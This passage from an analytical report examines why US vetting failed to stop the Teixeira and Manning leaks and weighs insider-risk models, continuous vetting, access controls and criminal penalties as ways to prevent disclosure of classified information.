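A full report would not have prevented the first disclosures, because Teixeira had already been posting for about five months when a colleague first noticed him reading intelligence. But a full report on 15 September 2022 would have reached security officials almost seven months before his arrest on 13 April 2023 and more than three months before the photographs. The Air Force Inspector General thinks officials would probably have restricted his access and shortened the disclosures by several months.

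The unit's practices made his behaviour easier to excuse. It encouraged its computer technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. Some personnel believed that anyone with the right clearance and a login could read whatever was on the network. The reporting rules were inconsistent, and some members thought that telling a supervisor was enough. On quiet nights, only a crew of three was in the facility, mainly to watch the heating and ventilation and answer the phones. No system monitored what they printed.

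Teixeira was serving on federal orders, so his supervisors had to coordinate any discipline with a squadron in Maryland. Some witnesses said this took extra time, and the Air Force Inspector General concluded that supervisors might give a verbal warning or write a memo for the file instead.

Beginning in September 2023, Air National Guard leaders disciplined 15 people, ranking from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit*. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing, and the Guard permanently removed two other commanders it had already suspended. Teixeira's supervisors knew he kept reading material he had no need to read, but the investigation found no evidence that they knew he was disclosing anything.

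Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. That November a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

### Three faults and the case for stricter vetting

People often describe both cases as failures of vetting. They involve at least three different faults:

| Fault | Manning | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators discounted a warning | No evidence of this | Granted a clearance despite negative information |
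| Information did not reach those who needed it | Lim did not learn of the April email | The unit never saw the investigators' findings; security officials received a diluted account |
| Supervisors knew and did not act | Commanders overrode advice against deployment; Balonek did not use the security reporting channel | Three people withheld what they knew |

A more thorough investigation would not have corrected any of these failures. Manning's outbursts at Fort Drum came after she joined the Army, and investigators apparently already had the papers on Teixeira's suspension. More interviews at his school might have given them a fuller account of the same event, but probably would have told them nothing about secrets.

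A stricter rule that denied clearance to everyone who had been suspended for threatening remarks as a teenager would have kept Teixeira from seeing the documents. But nearly all the others it excluded would never have leaked anything, for the same reason that most people with an arrest record don't. The Air Force might still want such a rule to keep people who have talked about guns and racial threats off its bases, but that has little to do with leaks.

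Sharing the investigators' findings with Teixeira's unit seems more promising. The Air Force Inspector General thinks the unit might have acted faster if it had known about the concerns in Teixeira's file. That is plausible for the security officials, who received only a weakened account in January 2023 and might have asked more questions, but less so for the three people who withheld what they knew. They had watched him ignore orders to stop reading intelligence, and if that didn't lead them to share what they knew, it is hard to see why an old incident at school would have.

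Sharing also has drawbacks. An applicant like Ellen Marsh tells investigators about her debts and any mental health treatment partly because she expects them not to tell her manager. If every supervisor received a summary, some applicants would hide more, and some supervisors would hold old problems against employees who had since resolved them. A unit could reduce both risks by giving the summary only to its security officer.

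Supervisors' failure to act probably did the most harm in both cases, and stricter vetting could make them less likely to act. The people who withheld reports about Teixeira feared what security officials would do to him. If officials revoke clearances more readily, supervisors have more reason to fear reporting a colleague who may only be curious. Manning's commanders sent her to Iraq because they were short of analysts, and rejecting more applicants would presumably worsen such shortages.

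Background investigations may also have made people less watchful of coworkers who had passed them. Members of Teixeira's wing told inspectors that they trusted coworkers without verifying their access or need-to-know. The National Research Council committee had worried that the polygraph could have the same effect. The wing's habits had several causes, including poor training, so they don't prove that clearances make people complacent. But the favourable decision in June 2021 didn't justify ignoring what Teixeira was doing in September 2022.

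### Would the warnings have looked serious at the time?

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Caslen and the Air Force investigators were at risk of it because they started with a known offender and looked for things that others should have noticed. Their witnesses also knew the outcome, and some had reason to say that they had given a warning or had never received one.

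A fair test would compare Manning and Teixeira with everyone else who showed the same signs. Nobody appears to have published a count of cleared people who were suspended from school over threats, were refused a gun permit, or deployed as soldiers against a specialist's advice, and who never leaked anything. The military services could count at least some of these cases from their own records.

Without such figures, the next best evidence is what people wrote or did before they knew about the disclosures. By this measure, the warnings about Teixeira's conduct at work are strong. His supervisors wrote memos about it in September, October and January, and twice ordered him to stop, all before they knew he had leaked anything, so hindsight cannot have shaped the memos.

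The evidence that people recognised Manning as a security risk is weaker. The advice not to deploy her shows that people were worried at the time, but their concern seems to have been her temper and welfare. Nobody is reported to have warned in 2009 that she might disclose documents. Many units must have soldiers who shout at superiors, and throwing chairs is at most an indirect sign of how someone will treat classified files. Removing her would have prevented the leak largely by luck, much as refusing Snowden over his quarrels at the CIA would have.

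The school incident is weak evidence in the same way. The police took it seriously in 2018 and 2019, so the concern wasn't invented afterwards, but they were deciding whether Teixeira, then a teenager, should own a gun, not whether he would disclose classified information.

Repeatedly reading intelligence after an order to stop is much closer to the harm that a clearance is meant to prevent, but most people who do it are probably curious or bored. The unit invited technicians to intelligence briefings and was vague about need-to-know, so many of them may have browsed intelligence. The Air Force Inspector General does not say how many did.

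Teixeira's supervisors could have restricted his access without knowing whether he would leak. He had broken a direct order, and he could maintain the network without reading the intelligence on it. Cutting him off from that material would have had almost no effect on the unit if he had turned out to be harmless, whereas refusing a clearance to a harmless applicant can deprive that person of a career and the government of an employee. Officials can therefore restrict access on a much less reliable warning than they would need to refuse a clearance.

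The unit's memos were also weak warnings because having several on file did not make Teixeira stand out. According to the Air Force Inspector General, a number of airmen in the wing were receiving informal memos instead of formal discipline. Nobody has publicly accused any of the others of leaking.

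## Monitoring cleared people and limiting what they can reach

Jack Teixeira may have begun posting classified intelligence only about eight months after adjudicators cleared him. A background investigation describes a person only up to the day it ends. After that, some people fall deeper into debt, divorce, miss promotions, or change their minds about the government they work for. Ellen Marsh might pay off her credit cards within a year and come to hate her manager in her fourth year with a clearance, but her file would still show the debts and no grievance.

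Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, quote Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee convicted of espionage. Dolce's mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors diagnosed his wife with cancer. He said that most of his spying took place in the three years before his wife died. No investigator could have found any of this when he first applied for a job.

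The government can monitor people after it clears them. It can also limit what each person can read or carry away, so that security depends less on having judged them correctly.

### The critical path

The best-known model of how a trusted employee turns is the "critical path", which Shaw, a psychologist, has developed with several colleagues over about twenty years. He and Sellers set it out in a CIA journal in 2015. It has four steps:

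| Step | What it covers | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Personal predisposition | Mental illness or addiction, difficulty getting on with others, earlier rule-breaking, risky contacts | The Navy spy John Walker's arrest for burglary in 1955, before he enlisted |
| Stressor | Personal, professional or financial trouble | Dolce's bereavements |
| Concerning behaviour | Conduct at work that others could notice | The FBI agent Robert Hanssen's hacking of his supervisor's computer |
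| Poor organizational response | Ignoring the problem, or reacting so harshly that it gets worse | A dismissed executive who hacked his old company and blamed the humiliating way its security staff had treated him |

Shaw and Sellers think that people usually go through the steps in roughly this order and that the risk rises as the factors accumulate. A sensible manager can stop someone from going further. I think the last step is the most useful part of the model because it treats the employer as one of the causes. Teixeira's supervisors fit this step, since they repeatedly wrote memos while he continued to read intelligence.

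Most of the evidence for the model comes from people who had already offended. In one 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. They also report that 92 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a conflict with a colleague, before giving classified information to a foreign government. This is very weak evidence, because nearly everyone has such an experience at some point in a career.

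Some of the signs also look significant only in hindsight. Shaw and Sellers mention that Ana Montes spent summers with her family in Puerto Rico and a college year in Madrid, and that she once left an urgent meeting at the Pentagon. Many loyal analysts must have done similar things. Other signs came too late to be warnings, as when Hanssen broke into the computer after he had already spied for years.

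The model's developers have described one small comparison with people who did not offend. On a risk score built from the model, employees known to be in good standing averaged 14.8, those referred for investigation 27.0, and known offenders 51.7. This order fits the model, but the developers call the results preliminary. If the scorers knew who had offended, or had more information about the offenders, the comparison would overstate the difference in scores. The averages also do not show how many harmless employees score as high as a typical offender, which an agency needs to know before acting on a score.

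The model could still be useful if very few people show all four factors, as Shaw and Sellers believe. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of 4 million cleared people do, and that this group of 4,000 includes all 50 of the offenders assumed earlier for each year. Then 1 in 80 people in the group would offend that year. That risk would easily justify talking to someone, but not ending their career. This calculation also assumes that the model misses no offenders, which is certainly false.

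In his later *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw calls the model a "useful heuristic" and describes several recent additions as hypotheses. His company sells training in the model, which more than 2,000 practitioners have taken, and a short version of the model produces a risk score in about 20 minutes. The model seems sensible as a checklist for a worried manager, but nobody appears to have published the sensitivity or false-positive rate needed to justify using the score to decide who keeps a clearance.

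### Eighty-three people who took Defense Department material

In *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) looked for warning signs in a larger set of cases, those of 83 people who deliberately removed Defense Department material without permission. All 83 were arrested after 19 November 1985 and had been convicted or had pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. Using only public sources, two researchers separately coded each case on 392 variables, and a third settled any remaining disagreements.

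The sample consists mainly of espionage cases. Sixty-three of the 83 people passed or tried to pass material to a foreign person, organization or government, and only three gave it to journalists. At least 17 held no clearance when they began.

The researchers borrowed ten possible warning signs from threat assessment, a method that psychologists and police use to prevent targeted violence. Sixty-five of the 83 showed at least one before their arrest. The most common were:

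| Sign before arrest | Offenders, of 83 |
|---|---|
| Someone noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour | 32 |
| Told someone who was neither an accomplice nor a handler | 21 |
| Had a setback at work that contributed to the decision | 20 |
| Made arrangements in case of arrest | 16 |
| Planned the removal, for example by scouting hiding places | 15 |
| Showed worrying interests, such as surveillance technology | 12 |

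A sign that appears before an arrest may still come after the offence has begun. A person who tells a friend that he is taking documents has usually started taking them, and getting a foreign passport for an escape may be part of the crime. Such signs could help a security officer cut a disclosure short, but most could not have prevented the first disclosure. The setbacks at work are more useful for prevention because they came before the decision to commit the offence. However, they are also very common among people who never take anything, and Jaros and colleagues had no comparison group.

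In 23 of the 32 cases where someone noticed, someone also reported it. Jaros and colleagues do not say whether those reports led to the arrests or security officials ignored them, so the figure could mean that reporting works or that it fails. They also did not classify how investigators first came to suspect each offender. The closest figure is that 28 of the 83 offenders had contact at some point with an undercover agent or informant, so the authorities suspected at least a third of them before the arrest.

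They do not report how long offenders had held access before they began, either. But for 74 of the 83 there was no sign that they had sought the job in order to take material, which agrees with other research finding that most spies turned after they joined. For 79 offenders the researchers could measure the time between the first known step, such as taking a document home or contacting a recipient, and the arrest:

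- 32 lasted two years or less
- 36 lasted between two and ten years
- 11 lasted longer than ten years, including Montes

Their summary says that most lasted less than two years, but 32 of 79 is about 40 percent. Even 40 percent is a good argument against relying on a new investigation every five years, as the government used to do for many cleared people, because someone in the first group could start and be caught between two investigations.

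The study offers less support for what the government has chosen to monitor. All 83 offenders matched the guideline on handling protected information, but only because taking the material was itself a violation, and just one had a separate history of security violations. Twenty-five matched the guideline on criminal conduct and 21 the one on finances, although money was a motive for 40. Jaros and colleagues conclude that greed was a more common motive than debt. A system that watched for arrests and debts would have found something on at most 46 of the 83, and only if no offender had both kinds of trouble.

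The true number may be higher, because newspapers and court papers rarely cover a defendant's credit history. Public sources probably miss many private problems. Only 12 of the 83 matched any part of the alcohol guideline, a far smaller share than the 20 of 24 in the study that Shaw and Sellers cite.

### How continuous vetting works

If Marsh fell behind on a new loan two years after receiving her clearance, continuous vetting would go roughly like this:

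1. Marsh has already agreed to continuing checks, and her sponsor has enrolled her in a system that DCSA usually runs.
2. Software compares her details with criminal, terrorism and financial databases and other public records, and finds the overdue loan.
3. The system sends an alert to security staff.
4. An analyst checks that the record really is hers, how serious it is, and whether she or someone else has already reported it.
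5. If the loan still raises doubts, investigators ask her and others about it. An adjudicator then decides whether she keeps her eligibility, and her access may be suspended in the meantime.

In May 2026 DCSA (2026) announced that cleared contractors would no longer need periodic reinvestigations. Instead, they fill in a new questionnaire every five years, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for cleared workers.

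Agencies have finished enrolling national security personnel in continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. By the quarter from April to June 2026, they had enrolled 78 percent of everyone they vet, up from 72 percent three quarters earlier, and the council hopes to reach the rest by September 2028. Contractors make up about a quarter of DCSA's enrolments. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison 2026) puts their number at 948,000, while ClearanceJobs puts it at 984,000, so one of them probably swapped two digits. Either figure implies that DCSA has enrolled nearly 4 million people in total.

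DCSA is not keeping up with the alerts. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in that quarter. Contractors complain that unresolved alerts stop employees from moving to new programmes, and DCSA has had trouble contacting some of the people concerned. The Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

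Agencies seem to count alerts differently, so the total number is hard to determine. The scale of the Council's chart shows that DCSA handled fewer than 180,000 in every quarter since late fiscal 2022. The Department of Homeland Security alone reported more than 500,000 in a recent quarter, according to Jamison. Its reviews took 13 days on average, and it rated 92 percent of the alerts as low risk and 2 percent as high risk. The underlying data may also be wrong. When GAO checked clearance statistics, it found that 86 percent of the figures on continuous vetting were inaccurate or incomplete.

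### Whether continuous vetting stops disclosures

Continuous vetting almost certainly finds some arrests and debts sooner than a check every five years would. The Council separates alerts about unreported problems from alerts about problems security staff already knew about, and says the system keeps producing new information. But its published measures cover only enrolment, speed and the number of alerts, not how many disclosures were prevented or how many alerts led to someone losing access.

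The most favourable evidence is a GAO survey of 45 departments and agencies. Most said that continuous vetting had helped to reduce risk, save money, increase efficiency or bring other benefits, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*, a news story reposted by the National Association of Federal Veterinarians. An agency could truthfully have agreed if it had only saved money, and one that believed its risk had fallen would have had no obvious way to confirm it.

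Monitoring has the same problem as screening applicants, which is that offenders are rare. By the job-board post's estimate, there are about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on each quarter for every hundred people enrolled, which would be about 180,000 a year for 4 million people. Even if all 50 assumed offenders set off an alert, only 1 alert in 3,600 would concern an offender. Nearly all the rest would be about divorces, drink-driving arrests and late payments among people who will never disclose anything.

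Nobody appears to have published a study of whether people under continuous vetting disclose fewer secrets, and such a study would be difficult because offenders are so rare. Agencies enrolled their staff in stages, so researchers could in principle have compared early groups with later ones. But suppose half of 4 million people had been enrolled for a year and the other half had not. Without any effect from vetting, each half would have about 25 offenders on average. If vetting prevented a fifth of the offences, the enrolled half would have about 20, a difference that could easily occur by chance. Minor security violations are much more common, so a study of those would be feasible and useful, but it would not establish whether continuous vetting prevents spying and leaking.

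In *Continuing Assessment of Cleared Personnel in the Military Services*, Bosshardt, DuBois and Crawford (1991) wrote that there was little information on whether the military's monitoring of cleared people worked. They also noted that the rules assumed a strong connection between general unsuitability and compromising secrets, and they called for research to test that assumption. The government has since automated the search for signs of unsuitability, but judging from published work, it does not appear to have done that research.

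The known cases suggest the method would catch some kinds of offender and miss others. With working alerts, the NSA would have learned of the CIA's 2009 entry on Snowden. But a search of police or credit records would not have found the memos about Teixeira, and Winner had no publicly known debts or arrests to find.

### Controls that do not depend on judging character

Other precautions work the same way whether or not the employee is loyal. The simplest is to let fewer people read each document, which doesn't require knowing who the offenders are. If 1 in 80,000 cleared people offends in a year, as assumed earlier, a report that a million people can open will have 12 or 13 offenders among its possible readers. If only 500 people can open it, there is about 1 chance in 160 that any of them is an offender.

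Narrowing access reduces the damage from offences more reliably than it reduces their number, because offenders can still take whatever they can reach. In the 23 cases where Jaros and colleagues knew both the offender's clearance and the classification of what was taken, no one had taken anything above their own level. Twenty-seven of the 83 offenders had improperly tried to see information outside their need-to-know. There is no record of the other 56 doing so, and many of them probably took what their jobs entitled them to read. Better enforcement of need-to-know would have done little to stop those people, but it might have stopped Manning and Snowden from collecting hundreds of thousands of documents each.

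Limiting access can also do harm, because an analyst who can see only what her current task requires may never notice that two reports describe the same plot. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government widened access because agencies had failed to share what they knew. I don't think anyone has shown what the right balance is between protecting information and sharing it, and it presumably differs between an analyst and a computer technician.

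Under a two-person rule, an employee cannot open or copy certain material unless a second person is present or approves. Bosshardt and colleagues found that several authors had recommended this rule and stricter need-to-know limits well before the disclosures that made both ideas popular again. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA's director announced a two-person rule for systems administrators. The rule should work against someone acting alone if the second person actually checks what the first is doing. In a busy office, the second person may soon start approving everything, and requiring two people for every routine task would be very expensive. The rule therefore suits a few powerful actions, such as copying files in bulk.

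Computer systems can also log who opens, prints or copies each file. A log helps prevent a disclosure only if software blocks an unusual download, someone reads the log in time, or employees know about it and expect to be caught. Otherwise it is mainly useful for finding out who was responsible.

None of these measures addresses information that people carry out on paper or memorize. Jaros and colleagues could determine how 45 offenders removed material. Seventeen carried it out in containers such as briefcases or gym bags, seven hid it on their bodies, and ten memorized it. Brian Regan, arrested in 2001, took more than 20,000 pages out in his gym bag. In 1985, a commission had recommended that every bag be subject to search on entering and leaving military sites, but the Defense Department did not adopt this, presumably because it was impractical. More than 25,000 people go in and out of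 the Pentagon each day. Jaros and colleagues suggest random inspections and fewer places to print, which would cost much less.

The precautions differ in whether they can block a disclosure or only help to trace it:

| Control | Can it block a disclosure? | Does it help identify the person afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Yes, of anything the person cannot open | Yes, because there are fewer suspects |
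| Two-person rule | Yes, unless the second person helps or does not look | Yes, because there is a witness |
| Logging | Only if software or a reviewer reacts in time | Yes |
| Searches at the exit | Yes for paper and devices, but not for memory or email | Only if the search finds something |

### What changed after Manning and Teixeira

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, in response to Manning's disclosures. It required agencies that use classified computer networks to put a senior official in charge of protecting those networks and to set up an insider-threat programme. Under standards issued in 2012, these programmes monitor what people do on classified networks, train staff to report warning signs, and combine personnel, security and computer records so that one team can see them all. Such a team might have put together what Manning's superiors each knew separately.

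Later cases show that the reforms did not reach everyone. Snowden began copying documents in bulk in July 2012, nine months after the order. In August 2016 the authorities arrested Harold Martin, a contractor accused of taking 50 terabytes of data over two decades and keeping it in his home, car and shed. Teixeira started more than ten years after the order, in a building where no system monitored printing. An insider-threat programme can therefore be formally in place for years while people remove large amounts of material. Nobody knows how many other people the order stopped or discouraged, so these cases don't prove that it failed.

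The evidence that monitoring helps identify people after they disclose something is much better. In 2010 the authorities found Manning because she had confided in a hacker, who reported her. In 2017 the government learned that *The Intercept* had a classified report and checked who had printed it. Six people had, according to the FBI's affidavit, and one of them, Reality Winner, had used her work computer to exchange emails with the news site. The FBI arrested her within days. The logs led to a conviction, but *The Intercept* still published the report. Logs might also discourage other people who care about being caught.

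Logs are also useful only once somebody knows to search them. Teixeira was arrested more than a year after the first posts that the FBI attributes to him, and for most of that time nobody outside his online circle seems to have known that the documents had been leaked.

In the summer of 2023, after Teixeira's arrest, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the department to account for all its secure rooms, better detect electronic devices in them, appoint officers to control Top Secret material, and set up a joint office for insider threats. These steps target real weaknesses in places like Teixeira's base. There appears to be no public evaluation of whether they have reduced disclosures. Any such evaluation would face the same problem of small numbers as a study of continuous vetting.

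They also do little to ease the fear of an overreaction that kept members of Teixeira's unit quiet. Bosshardt and colleagues studied four programmes for people in especially sensitive jobs, such as work with nuclear weapons, and thought one of their most promising features was that they could take someone off duty without punishing them. If Teixeira's supervisors could have cut off his access to intelligence for a month with no mark on his record, they would have had much less reason to write a memo and file it away.

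## Whether signed obligations and criminal penalties deter disclosure

Limiting what Ellen Marsh can open reduces the harm she could do. The government also tries to deter her by having her sign a promise not to disclose secrets and threatening to punish her if she breaks it. This could work even if adjudicators misjudged her.

### What Marsh signs

The U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, or Standard Form 312, is a two-page contract. Signers of the 2013 edition promise never to reveal classified information unless they have verified that the government authorized the recipient to receive it, or have written permission. The promise covers unmarked and spoken information, and it lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing.

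An employee who breaks her signed nondisclosure agreement may lose her clearance and her job. The government can ask a court to block a disclosure, and by signing she gives up any money she earns from one, such as book royalties. She keeps her existing rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Those channels might prevent some leaks by giving a worried employee a lawful alternative, if she trusts the people who would receive her report.

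The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, explains in its *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* that the form is mainly meant to inform people of their duties and the consequences of neglecting them. The form also makes civil and administrative action easier.

Several of the main criminal laws on disclosure apply to everyone, whether or not they have signed anything, so a signature adds less to the threat of prison than one might expect. But it makes it harder for people to claim that they didn't know the rules. In the prosecution of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who disclosed a colleague's name to a journalist, the judge cited his training in the classification system as a reason to think he understood what he was revealing.

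### Criminal penalties

No single US law punishes every disclosure of protected government information. Mulligan and Elsea (2023), in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, describe a patchwork of overlapping statutes for Congress. The main ones are:

| Law | What it punishes | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, section 793 | Giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it, or losing it through gross negligence | 10 years |
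| Espionage Act, section 794 | Passing such information to a foreign government | Life, or death in some cases |
| Espionage Act, section 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or intercepted communications | 10 years |
| Title 18, section 1924 | Removing classified material to keep it somewhere unauthorized | 5 years |
| Title 18, section 641 | Stealing government property or records | 10 years |
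| Intelligence Identities Protection Act | Revealing a covert agent's identity | 15 years |

Prosecutors can charge each disclosure separately, and each charge raises the maximum possible sentence. Judges often impose much less than the maximum. Reality Winner received 63 months, about half of what section 793 allows for a single count.

Mulligan and Elsea report that no court has acquitted a leaker on the ground that the public interest justified an otherwise unlawful disclosure. Prosecutions for gross negligence appear to be rare. Punishment is also poorly suited to preventing carelessness, because a person who leaves a notebook on a train never decided to disclose anything. At most, the threat of it might make people more careful.

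### Losing the clearance

Most people with clearances are more likely to face damage to their careers than prosecution. An agency can withdraw Marsh's clearance without a criminal conviction. She could then no longer work on a Top Secret programme, either for her current employer or for another contractor.

How much people fear losing a clearance depends on their other job prospects. An engineer who has spent her career on classified satellites may have few other possible employers, but a programmer might earn as much at a bank. Dell soon found Edward Snowden uncleared work after the CIA turned him away in 2010. There seem to be no published figures on the later careers of people who lose their clearances.

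Employers can also discipline people for leaking unclassified information, as the Congressional Research Service points out, although whistleblower laws give some protection. But an agency must identify a leaker before dismissing her, just as a prosecutor must before charging her.

### What has to be true for a penalty to deter

A penalty will deter Marsh only if she thinks about it before acting, believes she might get caught, and dislikes that prospect more than she wants to disclose. Economists often multiply the chance of punishment by its severity. If she expects a 1 in 50 chance of conviction and a ten-year sentence, the expected punishment is about ten weeks in prison. Doubling either the chance or the sentence raises it to about five months.

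Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from ordinary crime such as burglary and drink-driving. Criminologists have found fairly consistently that raising the chance of getting caught reduces such crime, for example when police patrol the streets where most of it happens. Adding years to sentences that are already long seems to do little, because many offenders don't know what the sentence is and the later years are too remote to matter much to them.

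It is uncertain how far this applies to leaks. Cleared people have good jobs to lose and have signed a document listing the criminal laws, so they may be easier to deter than burglars. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so the agency may not notice until the contents appear in a newspaper. If the certainty of being caught matters most here too, the share of leakers the government catches is a better guide to deterrence than the criminal sentences in the table.

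### Referrals and prosecutions

When an intelligence agency believes that someone has disclosed classified information without permission, it can send the Justice Department a formal notice called a crimes report. These referrals are the nearest thing to an official count of leaks:

| Year | Referrals | Year | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 44 | 2015 | 18 |
| 2010 | 33 | 2016 | 37 |
| 2011 | 41 | 2017 | 120 |
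| 2012 | 46 | 2018 | 88 |
| 2013 | 55 | 2019 | 71 |
| 2014 | 41 | 2020 | 55 |

The Federation of American Scientists obtained the figures for 2009 to 2015 from the Justice Department and published the 2016 figure in *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017). The 2020 figure is slightly doubtful, because a Justice Department letter gives 55 for the whole year while The Intercept (2021) gives 55 for the first three quarters. No official count for any later year appears to be public.

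Prosecutions are much rarer than referrals. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act. Observers usually attribute eight of them to the Obama administration. Agencies made 219 referrals from 2009 to 2013, or about 27 for each of those eight prosecutions. This ratio is approximate because a prosecution may concern a leak from years earlier. There is no official running total of prosecutions up to 2026.

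The chance of prosecution for any one leak is probably lower still. The Federation of American Scientists treats referrals as a reasonable guide to the number of separate leaks in a year, but Pozen's records indicate that agencies report only a small fraction of leaks. If they reported one in five, there would have been about 137 leaks for each prosecution.

A person who leaks repeatedly runs a greater risk of prosecution than someone who leaks once. If each disclosure carried a separate 1 in 137 chance of prosecution, someone who made 20 disclosures would have about a 14 percent chance overall. The FBI may never contact a leaker who stops after one or two, and that leaker is also the hardest to deter.

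The government has recently tried to increase the odds that leakers are prosecuted. In April 2025 the Attorney General made it easier for prosecutors to obtain journalists' records, and by March 2026 the Justice Department had subpoenaed Wall Street Journal reporters over an article about Iran, according to CBS News' *Justice Department defends decision to subpoena Wall Street Journal reporters*. The Pentagon and the Justice Department have also formed a joint task force to find and prosecute leakers, according to WMAL's *Hegseth* (2026). Without newer referral figures, nobody outside government can tell whether a larger share of leakers now face charges.

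### Pozen's explanation for the rarity

Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, argues that there are so few prosecutions partly because the government chooses not to use some of its powers. He thinks the usual explanation, that leakers are hard to identify and a trial could expose more secrets, is incomplete. When he wrote, the government reported few leaks, seldom subpoenaed reporters, and had shown little interest in using statutes whose violation would be easier to prove or in changing the procedures for handling secrets in court.

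Pozen thinks senior officials tolerate leaks partly because they benefit from them. Officials often "plant" information, giving it to reporters anonymously with approval. He also describes a large middle category, "pleaks", where it is unclear how far anyone approved. If the government punished every unapproved leak, readers could work out that any unpunished disclosure was a plant, and plants would lose their value as unofficial messages. Tolerance also placates Congress and the press, which might otherwise object more to official secrecy. Officials limit leaking through informal pressure on one another.

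In his reply, *Creaky Leviathan*, Sagar (2013) accepts that officials may benefit from planted stories but doubts that this explains the failure to punish unapproved disclosures that do real damage. By considering whose interests a story serves, political observers can often guess whether it was planted, so letting genuine leakers escape punishment would do little to disguise planted stories. A senior official with the power to declassify may also break no law by disclosing information, which would make the low rate of prosecution less puzzling.

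Sagar gives more weight to the obstacles to enforcement. If prosecutors routinely subpoenaed American reporters, leakers could go to foreign publishers, as Snowden did. News organisations and civil liberties groups also make aggressive enforcement politically difficult. The events of 2025 and 2026 support Pozen on one point, since the government evidently had investigative powers it had been holding back. But using them has brought the protests Sagar would expect, and may yet send more leakers abroad.

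The two largely agree about the people who matter most for clearances. Pozen concedes that informal pressure has little effect on the lower-level employees who are usually behind wholly unauthorized leaks. If senior officials are the source of most disclosures and rarely face charges, the average rate of prosecution understates the risk to someone like Marsh. If the government were willing to overlook nine in ten leaks, for example, the risk of prosecution for each of the others would be ten times the average.

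But the risk that deters her is the one she perceives. If she reads anonymous officials discussing secret operations in the newspaper every week, she may conclude that leaking is normal and safe. Prosecuting senior people could correct that impression. The Trump administration has charged the former FBI director James Comey with disclosing national defence information in 2016. But Law360's *DOJ Tries For Third Case Against Comey, Alleging Doc Leak* reports that this was the administration's third set of charges against him, so other officials may not take the case as a general warning about leaks.

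### People who leaked anyway

Some people have disclosed secrets while expecting to be punished. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War in 1971, said he had expected to spend the rest of his life in prison. Snowden left the country before the first articles appeared and then identified himself publicly, which suggests that he also expected consequences. A longer prison sentence would probably not have stopped either man, because each believed the disclosure was worth a great deal of suffering.

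Perhaps more often, fear changes how people disclose but not whether they do. Jack Teixeira reportedly took documents home because he feared being caught at work. In the study of 83 people who took Defense Department material, 16 had considered the risk of arrest and made arrangements for it, but carried on.

Prosecutors allege something similar about Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor who had held a Top Secret clearance for many years. *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026) reports a January 2026 indictment on six counts, each carrying up to ten years in prison. He allegedly told the reporter he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone asked questions. A prosecutor said Perez-Lugones was angry about recent government activity.

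In the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense*, an FBI official called the indictment "a clear message to all clearance holders". In October the FBI arrested another contractor with a Top Secret clearance, Ian Brinksman. According to Anews' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriends Substack* (2026), investigators allege that his girlfriend published information at least five times in 2026 that matched classified reports. If the allegations are true, he probably kept leaking after a widely reported prosecution for much the same conduct. The evidence against him includes database logs and badge records, which suggests he was quite likely to be caught.

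### People who held back

These cases can't show that penalties fail, because someone who decides not to leak leaves no record. For every leaker like Brinksman, there may be many employees who considered calling a reporter but didn't because of what they had signed. There may also be no such employees, if nearly everyone who keeps secrets does so out of loyalty, habit or lack of interest.

The Intercept (2021) reports that the Justice Department presented its leak indictments, including one in 2019 against the military analyst Henry Kyle Frese, as a way to deter others. Leak referrals fell from 120 in 2017 to 55 in 2020, which is consistent with deterrence but does not establish it.

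But 2017 was an exceptional year, so referrals would probably have fallen afterwards whatever prosecutors did. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) put the average from 2009 to 2016 at 39 referrals a year, so the 2020 number was still high. During the Obama administration's prosecutions, referrals rose from 33 in 2010 to 55 in 2013. Agencies may also refer more leaks when a president demands action, so referrals could rise during a crackdown even if leaking did not.

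An anonymous survey could ask cleared people how likely they think a leaker is to get caught, and whether they have ever been tempted to leak. The answers would be imperfect, but they would show whether employees believe the threat of punishment. For now, penalties probably deter people who would gain little from a disclosure and could easily be traced, such as an airman tempted to impress his friends, though they did not deter Teixeira. They are probably much less effective against someone who feels morally obliged to speak or is confident of escaping notice.

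### Penalties follow the information

The agreement covers classified information and unclassified information that meets the standards for classification while officials decide whether to classify it. It does not mention a company's trade secrets. If Marsh signed the agreement and then emailed her employer's unclassified business plan to a competitor, she would not have broken it.

The criminal laws are a little broader, but they too depend mainly on what the information is:

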